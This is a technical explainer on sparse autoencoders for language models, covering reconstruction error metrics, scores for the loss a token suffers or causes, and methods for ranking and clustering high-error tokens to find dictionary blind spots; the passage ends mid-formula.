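# Ranking and clustering high-error tokens to find what a sparse autoencoder misses

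## What a sparse autoencoder leaves out, and what counts as a blind spot

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that approximates the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs to find which concepts a model represents as it processes a text. The approximation is much worse for some words than for others. Researchers can rank and group the words with the largest errors to look for kinds of text that the dictionary covers poorly.

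### Encoding and decoding an activation

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, written $x$. It has $d$ numbers, with $d$ = 512 in the small research model Pythia-70M and 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B. A single one of these numbers rarely stands for anything a person could name. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from a hypothesis that would explain this, called superposition. Under this hypothesis, a model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so it gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap. Overlapping directions interfere with one another, so this works only when few features are active at once.

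An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It has $m$ latents, each a unit with its own direction, and $m$ is far larger than $d$: Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. The encoder turns the activation into $m$ coefficients, nearly all of them zero:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

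The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds one detector per latent, and a detector outputs a larger number the better the activation lines up with it. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder adds up what remains:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the dictionary direction of one latent, and the two $b$ terms are learned offsets. If only latents 12 and 907 are active, with coefficients 3 and 0.5, the reconstruction is the decoder offset plus three times direction 12 plus half of direction 907. Without using a predefined list of concepts, training adjusts the matrices and offsets until the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is small on average over a very large sample of activations.

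SAEs differ mainly in $\sigma$. The early ones used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, together with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. The penalty keeps most latents silent, but it also pulls the active coefficients towards zero, so the reconstruction comes out too small. Gao and colleagues used TopK instead, which keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent $i$ a learned threshold $\theta_i$. If $u_i$ is the detector's output, then

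$$\text{JumpReLU}(u_i) = u_i \ \text{ if } u_i > \theta_i, \quad 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose a detector outputs about 2.0 when its feature is present and about 0.3 when it is absent. ReLU lets the 0.3 through as a false alarm. Lowering the encoder's offset by 0.3 removes the false alarm but also cuts the true signal to 1.7. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 removes the false alarm and keeps the true signal at 2.0.

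The choice of $\sigma$ also affects where errors fall. A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents, $k$, for a comma as for a token in a dense line of source code. If the code token needs 80 directions and $k$ is 64, the SAE fails to reconstruct part of the activation even when its dictionary contains all 80. A JumpReLU SAE can use more latents on such a token. A large error alone therefore doesn't prove that the dictionary lacks a direction.

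### The error vector and its cost to the model

The error vector is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild:

$$e(x) = x - \hat{x}$$

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes what a sparse autoencoder leaves out as a mixture of structure poorly suited to a sparse dictionary and ordinary fitting errors. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) instead divides it into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a nonlinear remainder.

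Published SAEs usually come with two averages. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, which for a TopK SAE is simply $k$. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared distance of the activations from their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the mean activation. Many papers instead report "variance explained", which is 1 minus FVU. Comparing two SAEs makes sense only at similar L0, because an SAE can usually reach a lower error by using more active latents.

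A large error vector does not always harm the model, since the later layers may not use the missing part. To test this by splicing, a researcher runs the model up to the chosen layer, replaces the activation with its reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and compares the next-token predictions with the original ones.

The usual measure is next-token loss, or cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is measured in nats. If the next token is "Paris" and the intact model gave it a probability of 0.50, the loss is 0.693 nats. If splicing in the reconstruction lowers that probability to 0.25, the loss rises to 1.386 nats, an increase of 0.693. The loss increase can be negative for a single token, because a faulty reconstruction sometimes happens to raise the probability of the correct token.

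Loss depends only on the token that came next. KL divergence compares the whole set of predictions, with $P$ for the intact model, $Q$ for the spliced one, and a sum over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of predictions agree. Suppose the intact model gives "Paris" 0.5, "Lyon" 0.4 and "the" 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The loss on "Paris" does not increase, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats because splicing has swapped the probabilities of "Lyon" and "the".

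The error vector also complicates interpretation. If a researcher changes one latent's coefficient and passes the new reconstruction to the model, this also deletes $e$, so the measured effect combines both changes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives the standard remedy, which is to add only the difference, $x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$, and keep the error in place. This makes the edit cleaner but doesn't reveal what $e$ contains. In circuit analysis, which traces how internal parts of a model combine to produce an output, the error appears as a node with no interpretation. The Alignment Forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* argues that such nodes defeat the purpose of looking for interpretable circuits.

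### Failures that vanish in an average

Rajamanoharan and colleagues computed their fidelity scores on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so each score summarizes about two million tokens. Suppose an SAE raises the loss by 2 nats on 1% of the tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. The mean increase is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 nats, the same as for an SAE that raises the loss on every token by 0.02 nats. The second SAE leaves each correct token with 98% of its original probability, while the first leaves one in a hundred with about 14%, a fall from 0.70 to under 0.10, for example. That is about 20,000 bad failures in two million tokens. If most of them were in chemical formulas, the SAE would be a poor tool for studying how the model handles chemistry, and the mean would not reveal the problem.

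The choice of baseline can also make a score look too good. Many papers report the share of loss that an SAE "recovers" relative to replacing the activation with zeros. Zeroing the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 nats, an SAE that scored 98.2% would still raise it by 0.18 nats. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2% on this measure, but GPT-4 with that SAE inserted had the same loss as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. They recommend the compute comparison for that reason.

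FVU has a similar weakness, since it averages over directions as well as tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few coordinates take extreme values. These outliers put most of the variance along the first principal component (PC1), the single direction along which activations vary most. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the total splits as

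$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1's weight in the score, $w_1$, is about 0.999, so everything outside PC1 counts for roughly a thousandth of the score. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, so the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) understates the FVU outside PC1 by a factor of about 890. Qwen is the extreme case. In Gemma Scope 2, a released collection of SAEs, the FVU outside PC1 was only about twice the total FVU.

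Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, report a failure hidden by averaging over tokens. On Qwen3-8B, a standard SAE and two versions with a modified encoder all explained about 0.77 of the variance overall. On the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times too long and its explained variance was −184, compared with +0.33 and +0.25 for the modified versions. Naihin and Stambler note that dividing by the small variance within that quarter inflates the −184.

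Their explanation does not account for the tie. A reconstruction 9.5 times as long as the activation is off by at least 8.5 times the activation's length. If both scores used the same tokens and the same formula, errors of that size on a quarter of the tokens would come to some eighteen times the total variance and push the overall score far below zero. An independently trained SAE scored −136 on the same quarter, so the failure may well be real, but its reported size is hard to trust. The practical lesson is to compute the score separately for groups of tokens and to state its denominator.

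### Blind spots and two other complaints

A blind spot is a recurring type of input that the dictionary represents worse than comparable inputs. A single garbled token with a huge error is not a blind spot, because it doesn't recur. A group of tokens whose errors are large only because their activations have large norms doesn't count either, so tokens should be compared with others whose activations have similar norms. A blind spot is specific to a dictionary, a layer, and a body of text.

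Engels and colleagues give some reason to expect blind spots. They compared SAEs of different sizes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with an L0 near 60, and found that multiplying a small SAE's squared error on a token by a constant gives a good prediction of a larger SAE's error on the same token. Contexts that are hard to reconstruct mostly stay hard when latents are added. However, activation length alone could explain some of that agreement, and a list of tokens that remain hard doesn't yet identify a type of input that someone can describe.

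Other papers use "blind spot" differently. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for changes in the input that affect a representation too little. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SAEs to look for gaps in image generators rather than in the SAEs themselves.

People who say that an SAE "fails" often mean that its latents are hard to interpret, which is a separate problem from reconstruction error. Cunningham and colleagues measured interpretability by having a language model describe a latent from sample texts and then predict, from the description alone, where the latent would be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. Among the first five latents of one dictionary, a latent described as responding mainly to the number 5 scored 0.57, and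 one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. A low score means that the description is poor or that the latent has no simple description. We can't infer anything about the error vector from it, because a latent can be hard to describe and still help reconstruct the activations well. In Naihin and Stambler's SAEs, an automated judge accepted only about a fifth of the latents as interpretable, although the dictionaries explained 77% of the variance.

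Another common complaint is that the latents are useless for some task. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for steering a model to answer in a chosen language, in which a direction computed from raw activations scored 84.5 and the SAE version of the same method scored 42.3. The two methods worked at different layers, so the gap cannot be attributed to the dictionary. Even if the SAE version did worse in a fair comparison, that would not reveal a blind spot, because the SAE may have reconstructed the language information accurately but spread it over several latents, none of which steers the model well by itself.

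A dictionary without blind spots can therefore still be a bad one. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token. It could store a direction for every possible activation and reconstruct them all, but we would learn nothing from it.

The search for blind spots has six steps. A researcher scores every token in a test corpus by its error or its loss increase, ranks the tokens and keeps those above a cut-off, groups these high-error tokens into clusters, names each cluster, tests the name on new text, and diagnoses why the dictionary fails there. The steps come from separate studies, beginning with a ranking of GPT-2 tokens by their KL gap, and no published study appears to have tested all six together on one SAE. *ProbeLLM* (2026) collects, clusters and describes failures in a similar way, but the failures are language models' wrong answers.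 *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) is closer to this procedure, though it starts from error directions instead of high-error tokens. It breaks the error vectors into their main directions, treats each as a feature missing from the dictionary, and finds some of the clearest gaps in the whitespace of computer code.

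## Scoring a token by the loss increase it suffers or causes

The size of an error vector doesn't always match how much it harms the model's predictions, so a researcher may prefer to rank tokens by the loss increase from splicing. But attention layers copy information from each token to later ones, so a bad reconstruction of one token can raise the loss at a later one. Each token therefore needs two scores, one for the loss increase at its own position and one for the loss increase its reconstruction causes.

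### Damage suffered and damage caused

Take a text with $n$ positions. At each position $j$ the model predicts the next token, and $\ell_j$ is its loss on that prediction with no splicing. Splicing every token in the text changes this loss to $\ell_j^{\text{all}}$. The loss suffered at position $j$ is the difference:

$$S_j = \ell_j^{\text{all}} - \ell_j$$

Splicing token $i$ alone changes the losses to $\ell_j^{(i)}$. The loss caused by token $i$ is the total change over its own prediction and all later ones:

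$$C_i = \sum_{j=i}^{n} \big(\ell_j^{(i)} - \ell_j\big)$$

The sum starts at $i$ because a token in a GPT-style model cannot affect earlier predictions.

Suppose a text mentions "the treaty of 1847" and repeats the phrase thirty words later. The SAE reconstructs every activation well except the one for the first "1847", where the reconstruction still marks a date but loses the year. The prediction right after the date hardly depends on the year, so its loss rises by only 0.1 nats. At the second "treaty of", the model has to copy the year from the first mention and can't, so the probability of "1847" falls from 0.60 to 0.08 and the loss rises by 2.0 nats.

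| Token | Loss suffered | Loss caused |
|---|---|---|
| First "1847" | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| "of" before the second "1847" | 2.0 | 0 |

The reconstruction of "of" is fine, but ranking by loss suffered puts "of" at the top and may lead a researcher to look for a gap in the dictionary's coverage of prepositions. An increase of 2.0 would stand out in practice, since Delisle and Tan measured average increases between 0.08 (for GPT-2) and 0.24 nats per prediction across nine models.

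Ranking by loss caused can miss errors that do harm only in combination. Suppose two earlier tokens both carry the year. Each gets a caused score near zero, because when it alone is spliced, the model can still read the year from the other. Splicing both removes the year, but the resulting loss increase appears only in the suffered score. In general, the two scores have equal totals only when the effects of separate errors add up.

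Summing the loss increase to the end of the text also favours early tokens. In a text of 128 positions, the fifth token can affect 124 predictions, while the 120th can affect only nine. Counting a fixed number of later predictions, say 16, removes this advantage but misses longer-range effects, such as a year's effect on predicting the same year thirty words later. First-position tokens need separate treatment under either score, since an error that is small for the length of their activations can still increase the loss a lot.

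The scores also differ greatly in how much compute they need. The table gives the number of passes through the model for an example set of 16,000 texts of 128 tokens each (about two million tokens).

| Score | Passes per text | Passes for 16,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Suffered | 2 forward | 32,000 forward |
| Caused, exact | $n + 1$ forward | 2,064,000 forward |
| Caused, estimated from one gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 16,000 forward, 16,000 backward |

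Reusing stored results makes the exact caused score somewhat cheaper, because splicing token $i$ changes nothing at earlier positions or in earlier layers.

### Estimating the caused score from one gradient

Let $L$ be the loss summed over the whole text, and let $g_i$ be its gradient with respect to the activation $x_i$, which gives the rate at which $L$ changes as each number in $x_i$ changes. Splicing moves $x_i$ by $-e_i$, where $e_i$ is the error vector. If the rates stayed constant along the way, the loss caused would be

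$$C_i \approx -\,g_i \cdot e_i$$

A single backward pass, the computation used to obtain gradients in training, gives $g_i$ for every token. Because $L$ sums over the whole text, $g_i$ includes the token's effect on all later predictions.

In the treaty example, suppose the reconstruction of the date is missing three units along a "year" direction, and the loss initially rises by 0.5 nats for each unit removed. The estimated increase is 1.5 nats, but the true increase is 2.1 nats because the loss rises faster as the last of the year information is removed.

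*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approximation to choose the layer that matters most to each token's prediction. It multiplies the gradient by the whole activation to estimate the effect of setting that activation to zero. Measuring the effect exactly takes one forward pass for each of the nine candidate layers, plus one with the model intact. The estimate takes one extra backward pass, which uses about as much compute as a forward pass.

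When Zeng and colleagues zeroed the activations, layer 3 was the most important layer for every token, but the gradient estimate of the same operation ranked layer 3 first for only 15% of tokens. They prefer the estimate for their purpose because zeroing an early layer disrupts everything after it. Someone ranking tokens by damage, however, wants to include that later disruption.

Zeroing is a much bigger change than splicing, so the comparison may be too harsh. A closer comparison uses the error vectors of their own SAE, which they split into parts parallel and perpendicular to the gradient. The perpendicular part's dot product with the gradient is zero, so the estimate gives it no effect. Adding it back to the reconstructions raised the mean loss by 0.33 nats, while adding back the parallel part lowered it by only 0.11 nats.

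The estimate therefore works best as a filter. A researcher can compute it for every token, then compute the exact score for the highest-scoring tokens and for a random sample of the rest. The random sample shows how many harmful tokens the filter misses.

### Loss or KL divergence

In the formula for KL divergence, the factor $\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$ is the loss increase if token $v$ comes next. KL divergence is therefore the average loss increase when the next token is sampled from the intact model's probabilities.

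The loss increase for a single continuation can be far from that average. In the earlier example, where splicing swaps the probabilities of "Lyon" (0.4) and "the" (0.1), the loss increase is 0 if the text continues with "Paris", 1.39 if it continues with "Lyon" and −1.39 if it continues with "the". The same faulty reconstruction could rank at the top, middle or bottom by loss increase, depending on the next word in the text. The KL divergence is 0.42 nats in all three cases. This variation in loss averages out over millions of tokens but not in a ranking of single tokens, which is a good reason to rank by KL divergence.

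Wes Gurnee, whose ranking of GPT-2 tokens is described below, also preferred KL divergence, arguing that a faithful reconstruction should preserve all the probabilities. A reader of that work objected that we may not want an SAE to be so faithful. If splicing in the reconstruction sharply lowers the probability of the correct token, it has probably removed information the model had, but if it only reshuffles the probabilities of wrong tokens, the change may be noise that doesn't need explaining. The reader granted that changes in a model's confident errors might be worth explaining. Gurnee replied that KL divergence is a good compromise because it mostly ignores changes to tokens to which the intact model gave low probability.

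However, a KL ranking alone could miss damage that matters in a study of what the model knows about rare names, because it gives unlikely tokens so little weight. Suppose the correct next token is a rare surname to which the intact model gave a probability of 0.001, and splicing cuts this to 0.0001. The loss rises by 2.3 nats, but the surname adds only 0.0023 nats to the KL divergence. The same forward passes produce both the loss increase and the KL divergence, so it makes sense to store both.

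Neither score should be divided by a zeroing baseline before ranking. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes the scores in SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, including a KL score equal to 1 minus the ratio of the KL divergence after splicing to the KL divergence after zeroing. This can work for averages, but it can reverse the order of single tokens. A token with a KL divergence of 0.5 after splicing and 10 after zeroing scores 0.95, while one with 0.05 and 0.2 scores 0.75. The second token looks worse, although splicing changed its predictions much less.

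### When splicing lowers the loss

A negative score at a single position is often luck, like the −1.39 above. Over many tokens, though, the average score can be negative only if real text departs from the model's probabilities in a way that the reconstruction happens to correct. If real text followed those probabilities, the average loss increase would equal the average KL divergence, which is never negative.

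Zeng and colleagues report such a fall. Their SAE, trained on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, encodes each token at a layer chosen by the gradient and writes the reconstruction back at that layer. With 64 active latents, it lowered the mean loss by 0.20 nats, whereas a standard TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. They attribute the improvement to the SAE removing material that the model does not need for its prediction.

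The method uses the correct next token to choose the layer, but access to that token does not explain the result. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment using the model's own top guess instead, the loss fell by 0.21 nats.

On tokens where the model's top guess was already right, splicing lowered the loss by 0.44 nats, and where it was wrong, splicing raised the loss by 0.14. Splicing made the model more confident in its existing guesses, which lowers the average loss when enough of them are right. It also moved the predictions far from the original ones, with a reported KL divergence of 495, against 109 for the TopK SAE. These figures may be sums over 512-token contexts, since they cannot be ordinary per-token values in nats. When the researchers retrained the decoder to bring the KL divergence down to 98, the improvement disappeared and the loss rose by 0.07 nats.

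The published figures are also hard to reconcile. For the two groups of tokens to average out at −0.20, the model's top guess must have been right about 59% of the time. Yet the mean loss before splicing was about 4.0 nats. Even if the loss on correct guesses were zero, the loss on the rest would have to average 9.6 nats, which means giving the true token a probability of about 1 in 15,000. Perhaps the figures come from different samples of text. The size of the effect is doubtful until someone reproduces it.

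By contrast, Zeng and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE at each of the model's 16 layers, and every one raised the mean loss, by between 0.07 and 0.39 nats. A researcher searching for blind spots shouldn't count a fall in loss as a good reconstruction, because it is still a departure from the model under study. Averaging can also hide such departures. If half the tokens in a group score +1 and half score −1, their mean loss increase is zero, but their KL divergence is clearly positive.

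### The first ranking, on GPT-2

Gurnee published the first ranking of this kind in March 2024. The model was GPT-2 small, the SAEs were a public set trained on its residual stream, and the test text was two million tokens in 16,000 sequences of 128. Gurnee wanted to know whether SAE errors do more harm than their size alone would predict. For each activation $x$ with reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the experiment therefore drew a random vector $x_\epsilon$ at exactly the same distance:

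$$\|x_\epsilon - x\| = \|\hat{x} - x\|$$

Gurnee spliced in the reconstructions, then the random vectors. With every token in the context replaced, the reconstructions produced a mean KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random vectors did, depending on the layer, and a mean loss increase two to four times as large. The histograms showed the whole distribution shifted upwards, so a few extreme tokens did not account for the difference.

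The harm came from the direction of the error, not from the tendency of SAE reconstructions to be too short. When Gurnee kept the direction of the original activation and changed only its length to match the reconstruction, the KL divergence was almost zero. Restoring the reconstruction to its proper length did not help. On SAEs trained on the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads, the effect was weaker, at 0.9 to 1.7 times the random baseline.

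Errors in neighbouring tokens might reinforce one another in a way that independent random vectors don't. To rule this out, Gurnee spliced only the token at position 32 and measured the KL divergence over the next 16 tokens in 16,000 contexts. This is close to the caused score, but with a short window and KL divergence instead of loss. The effects were smaller, but at positions 32 and 33 the reconstruction still increased KL divergence more than twice as much as the random vector in every layer, except at position 33 in layer 11. Layer 11 is GPT-2 small's last layer, so a change there has little chance to affect other tokens.

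A further test drew 500 random vectors for each of several single tokens, all at position 48 and layer 6. Some reconstructions produced about as much KL divergence as a typical random vector, and others produced far more. This variation makes ranking tokens worth trying. Gurnee subtracted the random vector's KL divergence from the reconstruction's and looked for variables that predicted this KL gap. Position in the context and the angle between activation and reconstruction predicted it somewhat, and the number of active latents predicted it slightly. The gap correlated most strongly with the gap at other layers, so a token with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at others.

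Gurnee then averaged the gap over all occurrences of each vocabulary item and listed the 20 items with the highest averages at layer 6, leaving out items that occurred fewer than five times. The list had no obvious pattern. The gap varied widely between occurrences of the same item, which Gurnee took to mean that the failures depend on context. Many of the 20 items looked rare, but frequency did not correlate with KL gap across the vocabulary.

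Small samples explain how both can be true. Suppose 1,000 items occur five times each, all with a true mean gap of 0.1 nats and a standard deviation of 0.3 nats between occurrences. An average of five occurrences has a standard error of 0.3/√5, or about 0.13 nats, so the 20 highest averages would be near 0.42 nats by chance alone. Rare items fill the bottom of such a list for the same reason. The list also appears to use the runs in which Gurnee spliced every token, so it ranks items by the damage they suffered, and the autoencoder may have reconstructed some of them well. A researcher repeating the exercise should rank individual occurrences in context by the damage they cause.

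### The dispute over the random baseline

Gurnee offered several possible explanations for the KL gap, one of which was that the random vectors made a poor baseline. For a small change $\delta$ to an activation, KL divergence is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta$$

where the matrix $F$ records how strongly the predictions respond to each direction. (There is no first-order term, because KL divergence is at its minimum when $\delta$ is zero. The gradient shortcut for the caused score therefore fails for KL divergence, giving zero for every token.)

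Suppose activations have only two directions and predictions depend only on the first, with $F$ equal to 2 along the first and 0 along the second. Real activations have nine times as much variance along the first direction as along the second. Random noise of length $\epsilon$ has, on average, half its squared length along the first direction, which gives an average KL divergence of $0.5\epsilon^2$. Noise of the same length distributed like real activations has nine tenths of its squared length along the first direction, which gives $0.9\epsilon^2$. An SAE error distributed this way would look 1.8 times as harmful as random noise merely because it resembles real activations.

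*Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) found that directions do differ in this way. Pushing activations in GPT-2 small towards other real activations changed the output sooner than pushing them towards random ones with the same mean and covariance. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found the model more sensitive to pushes towards activations it had generated itself than to pushes in random directions. Heimersheim and Mendel did not test SAE errors, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about Gurnee's result.

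It also had a flaw, which Heimersheim later helped to identify. Moving from $x$ towards a target $x'$ means moving along $x' - x$, which partly erases $x$. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that such moves change the output more than moves that don't subtract $x$. They instead moved along the difference between two unrelated activations, $x_1 - x_2$, either taken from real text or generated at random with a matching covariance. Real and generated activations then gave nearly the same result, and Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post lowering confidence in its findings about sensitive directions.

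Lee and Heimersheim then reran Gurnee's comparison on about two million tokens. The SAE reconstructions again did far more damage than the original random vectors. Their average damage was "generally closer" to that of the new baselines, though the gap varied considerably between layers. At layer 6, SAEs with various values of L0 caused nearly the same KL divergence as the covariance-matched baseline. Engels and colleagues summarize the replies as showing that the effect disappears, which is fair for layer 6 but too strong for the other layers.

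The replies undermine the claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size, but they affect the ranking less. Lee and Heimersheim compared means and did not rank tokens again, and they list relying on means as a limitation. The dispute over the random baseline doesn't affect a ranking by plain KL divergence, which doesn't use one. Gurnee's top 20 depends on the baseline, and its order could change under a better one because the directions that matter may differ from token to token.

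Subtracting the baseline also favors tokens where the model is sensitive to any disturbance, and better random vectors would not fix this. Suppose that on two tokens, splicing in the reconstruction raises the loss three times as much as the random vector does, by 0.06 nats instead of 0.02 on one and by 0.6 instead of 0.2 on the other. The gaps are 0.04 and 0.4, so the second token ranks far higher only because the model is more sensitive there. A token that is sensitive at one layer may well be sensitive at the next, which could produce some of the correlation across layers that Gurnee found. The ratio is 3 for both tokens, so it would rank them equally, but it becomes unstable when the baseline is close to zero. The gap is useful for finding where errors do the most harm, and the ratio for finding where the dictionary does worse than its error size would predict.

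No published study appears to have repeated the per-token ranking by loss or KL divergence on newer SAEs, so it remains untested whether SAEs for current models have a stable set of tokens that they damage most. The closest evidence comes from Engels and colleagues, who found that tokens with large error vectors under a small Gemma SAE mostly keep them under a larger one. They did not rank tokens by loss, but when they spliced in parts of the error, the loss rose roughly in proportion to the size of the part. It is therefore plausible that the most damaging tokens also persist, at least on average. Delisle and Tan's experiments on nine models covered about 18,000 predictions each, but they published only the means.

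## Building the ranked list and allowing for known causes of high error

The tokens at the top of the list depend on which texts the researcher scored, how often those texts repeat one another, and where each token appears in its text. If the researcher doesn't allow for these influences, clustering may return groups such as "late positions" or "one long Finnish document", which reveal little about the dictionary.

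### Choosing the text

SAEs handle some kinds of text better than others. Gemma Scope, which released a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, measured the loss increase separately on parts of The Pile, a large, varied public collection of text. The loss rose least on a set of mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. The paper suggested, without testing either explanation, that the mathematics was easy because it is so formulaic and that Europarl was hard because the SAEs were trained on mostly English text. The small increase on mathematics may also have little to do with the dictionary, because a model that is nearly certain of the next token can often still predict it from a damaged activation.

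*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall et al., 2025) reports only averages over text like the models' own training data, so it is unclear whether the SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models have the same weakness.

The safest main corpus is text like the SAE's training data, since a failure there can't be explained by unfamiliar material. A researcher who plans to use the SAE on other text, such as legal documents or Finnish, should add that too and label every token with its source. The researcher can then compute each source's lift, which is its share of the high-error tokens divided by its share of all tokens. If Europarl supplies 10% of all tokens and 40% of the high-error ones, its lift is 4. That is worth reporting, but parliamentary speeches will then crowd rarer failures out of the overall ranking, so the researcher should also rank the tokens within each source separately.

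When the Gemma Scope team trained SAEs on a chat version of Gemma, they left out the fixed markers that open each user message, because the markers' activations are much longer than others and identical in every document. An SAE trained without these tokens will probably reconstruct them badly, so the ranking should exclude them. It should also exclude padding and the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, which both Gemma Scope teams left out of their averages.

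The other precaution is to score user prompts by KL divergence instead of loss, because KL divergence doesn't depend on what the user typed next. On these prompts, splicing in an SAE trained on the base model sometimes lowered the chat model's mean loss. The team's explanation is that post-training doesn't teach a chat model to predict what users write.

### Repeats, long documents and the cut-off

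Web text repeats licence notices, cookie banners and forum headers thousands of times. Later tokens can't affect an activation, so if 300 files open with the same licence, its highest-error token appears in the ranking 300 times with exactly the same reconstruction error. A repeated passage in the middle of a document is harder to spot because the different text before it changes the scores slightly. Comparing the 20 tokens that lead up to each high-error token finds both kinds of repetition.

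Long documents cause a similar problem. Engels and colleagues took 300 contexts of 1,024 tokens each and dropped the first 200 positions of each, which left about 247,000 activations. The top 1% of these is about 2,470 tokens. A single context in a language that the SAE handles badly could supply 824 of them, a third of the list.

A cap of, say, ten tokens per document prevents this. The ten should be chosen at random from the document's high-error tokens, since taking the highest ten would fill the list with extreme cases. Lift should be calculated from the uncapped counts, because the cap reduces the number of high-error tokens but not the total number of tokens. It should be reported with the number of documents behind it, since a lift of 30 from two documents is much weaker evidence than a lift of 5 from 200.

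The cut-off can be a fixed score or a fixed share of the tokens. A loss increase of 1 nat means the same thing for every SAE, but a squared error of 50 does not, because activation lengths differ between models and layers. A fixed share, such as the top 1%, works for any score but produces a list even for a dictionary with no serious failures, so the researcher should also report the score at the cut-off.

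The share of tokens kept as high-error also limits how rare a failure the later steps can find. Suppose chemical formulas make up 0.05% of two million tokens, or 1,000 tokens, and 30% of them score in the top 1%. They supply 300 of the 20,000 high-error tokens, a lift of 30, and 300 tokens are plenty for a clustering algorithm. If the researcher keeps only the top 0.1%, and 2% of the formula tokens qualify, 20 remain. The lift is still 20, but an algorithm could easily scatter so few tokens among other clusters. Running the analysis at two or three cut-offs is worthwhile, as is keeping a random sample of lower-scoring tokens for comparison.

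### Occurrences or vocabulary items

The list can rank single occurrences in context, or it can average the score over all occurrences of each vocabulary item. Averaging gives a shorter and more readable list, but chance can easily produce the top of it, as may have happened with Gurnee's top 20. Suppose there are $N$ items, each with $n$ occurrences, and every item has the same true mean $\mu$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ between occurrences. Under a normal approximation, an item needs an average of about

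$$\mu + z\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

to reach the top 20, where $z$ is the normal score that only a share $20/N$ of values exceed. For 10,000 items that share is 0.2% and $z$ is 2.88.

| Occurrences per item | Chance average needed to enter the top 20 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.29 standard deviations above the mean |
| 20 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.13 |

If each item occurs five times, 20 items will average about 1.3 standard deviations or more above the overall mean by chance, even though all items have the same true mean. Such a list can also leave out real failures, because an item whose true mean is one standard deviation above the rest would reach the 1.3 level only about a quarter of the time.

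Real scores are usually skewed, which makes things worse. Suppose 1% of all occurrences score 10, the rest score 0, and the high scores fall at random. The overall mean is 0.1. About 490 of the 10,000 items will have at least one high score among their five occurrences, so they will average 2 or more. About ten of these will have two high scores and average 4. Those ten would head the list by chance, with averages 40 times the overall mean.

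Raising the minimum to 100 occurrences removes most of the noise, but it also removes the rare items where one might expect trouble. A gentler remedy is to pull each average towards the overall mean $\bar{s}$, and to pull harder when there are few occurrences. For an item $v$ with $n_v$ occurrences and average score $\bar{s}_v$, the adjusted score is

$$\tilde{s}_v = \frac{n_v\,\bar{s}_v + k\,\bar{s}}{n_v + k}$$

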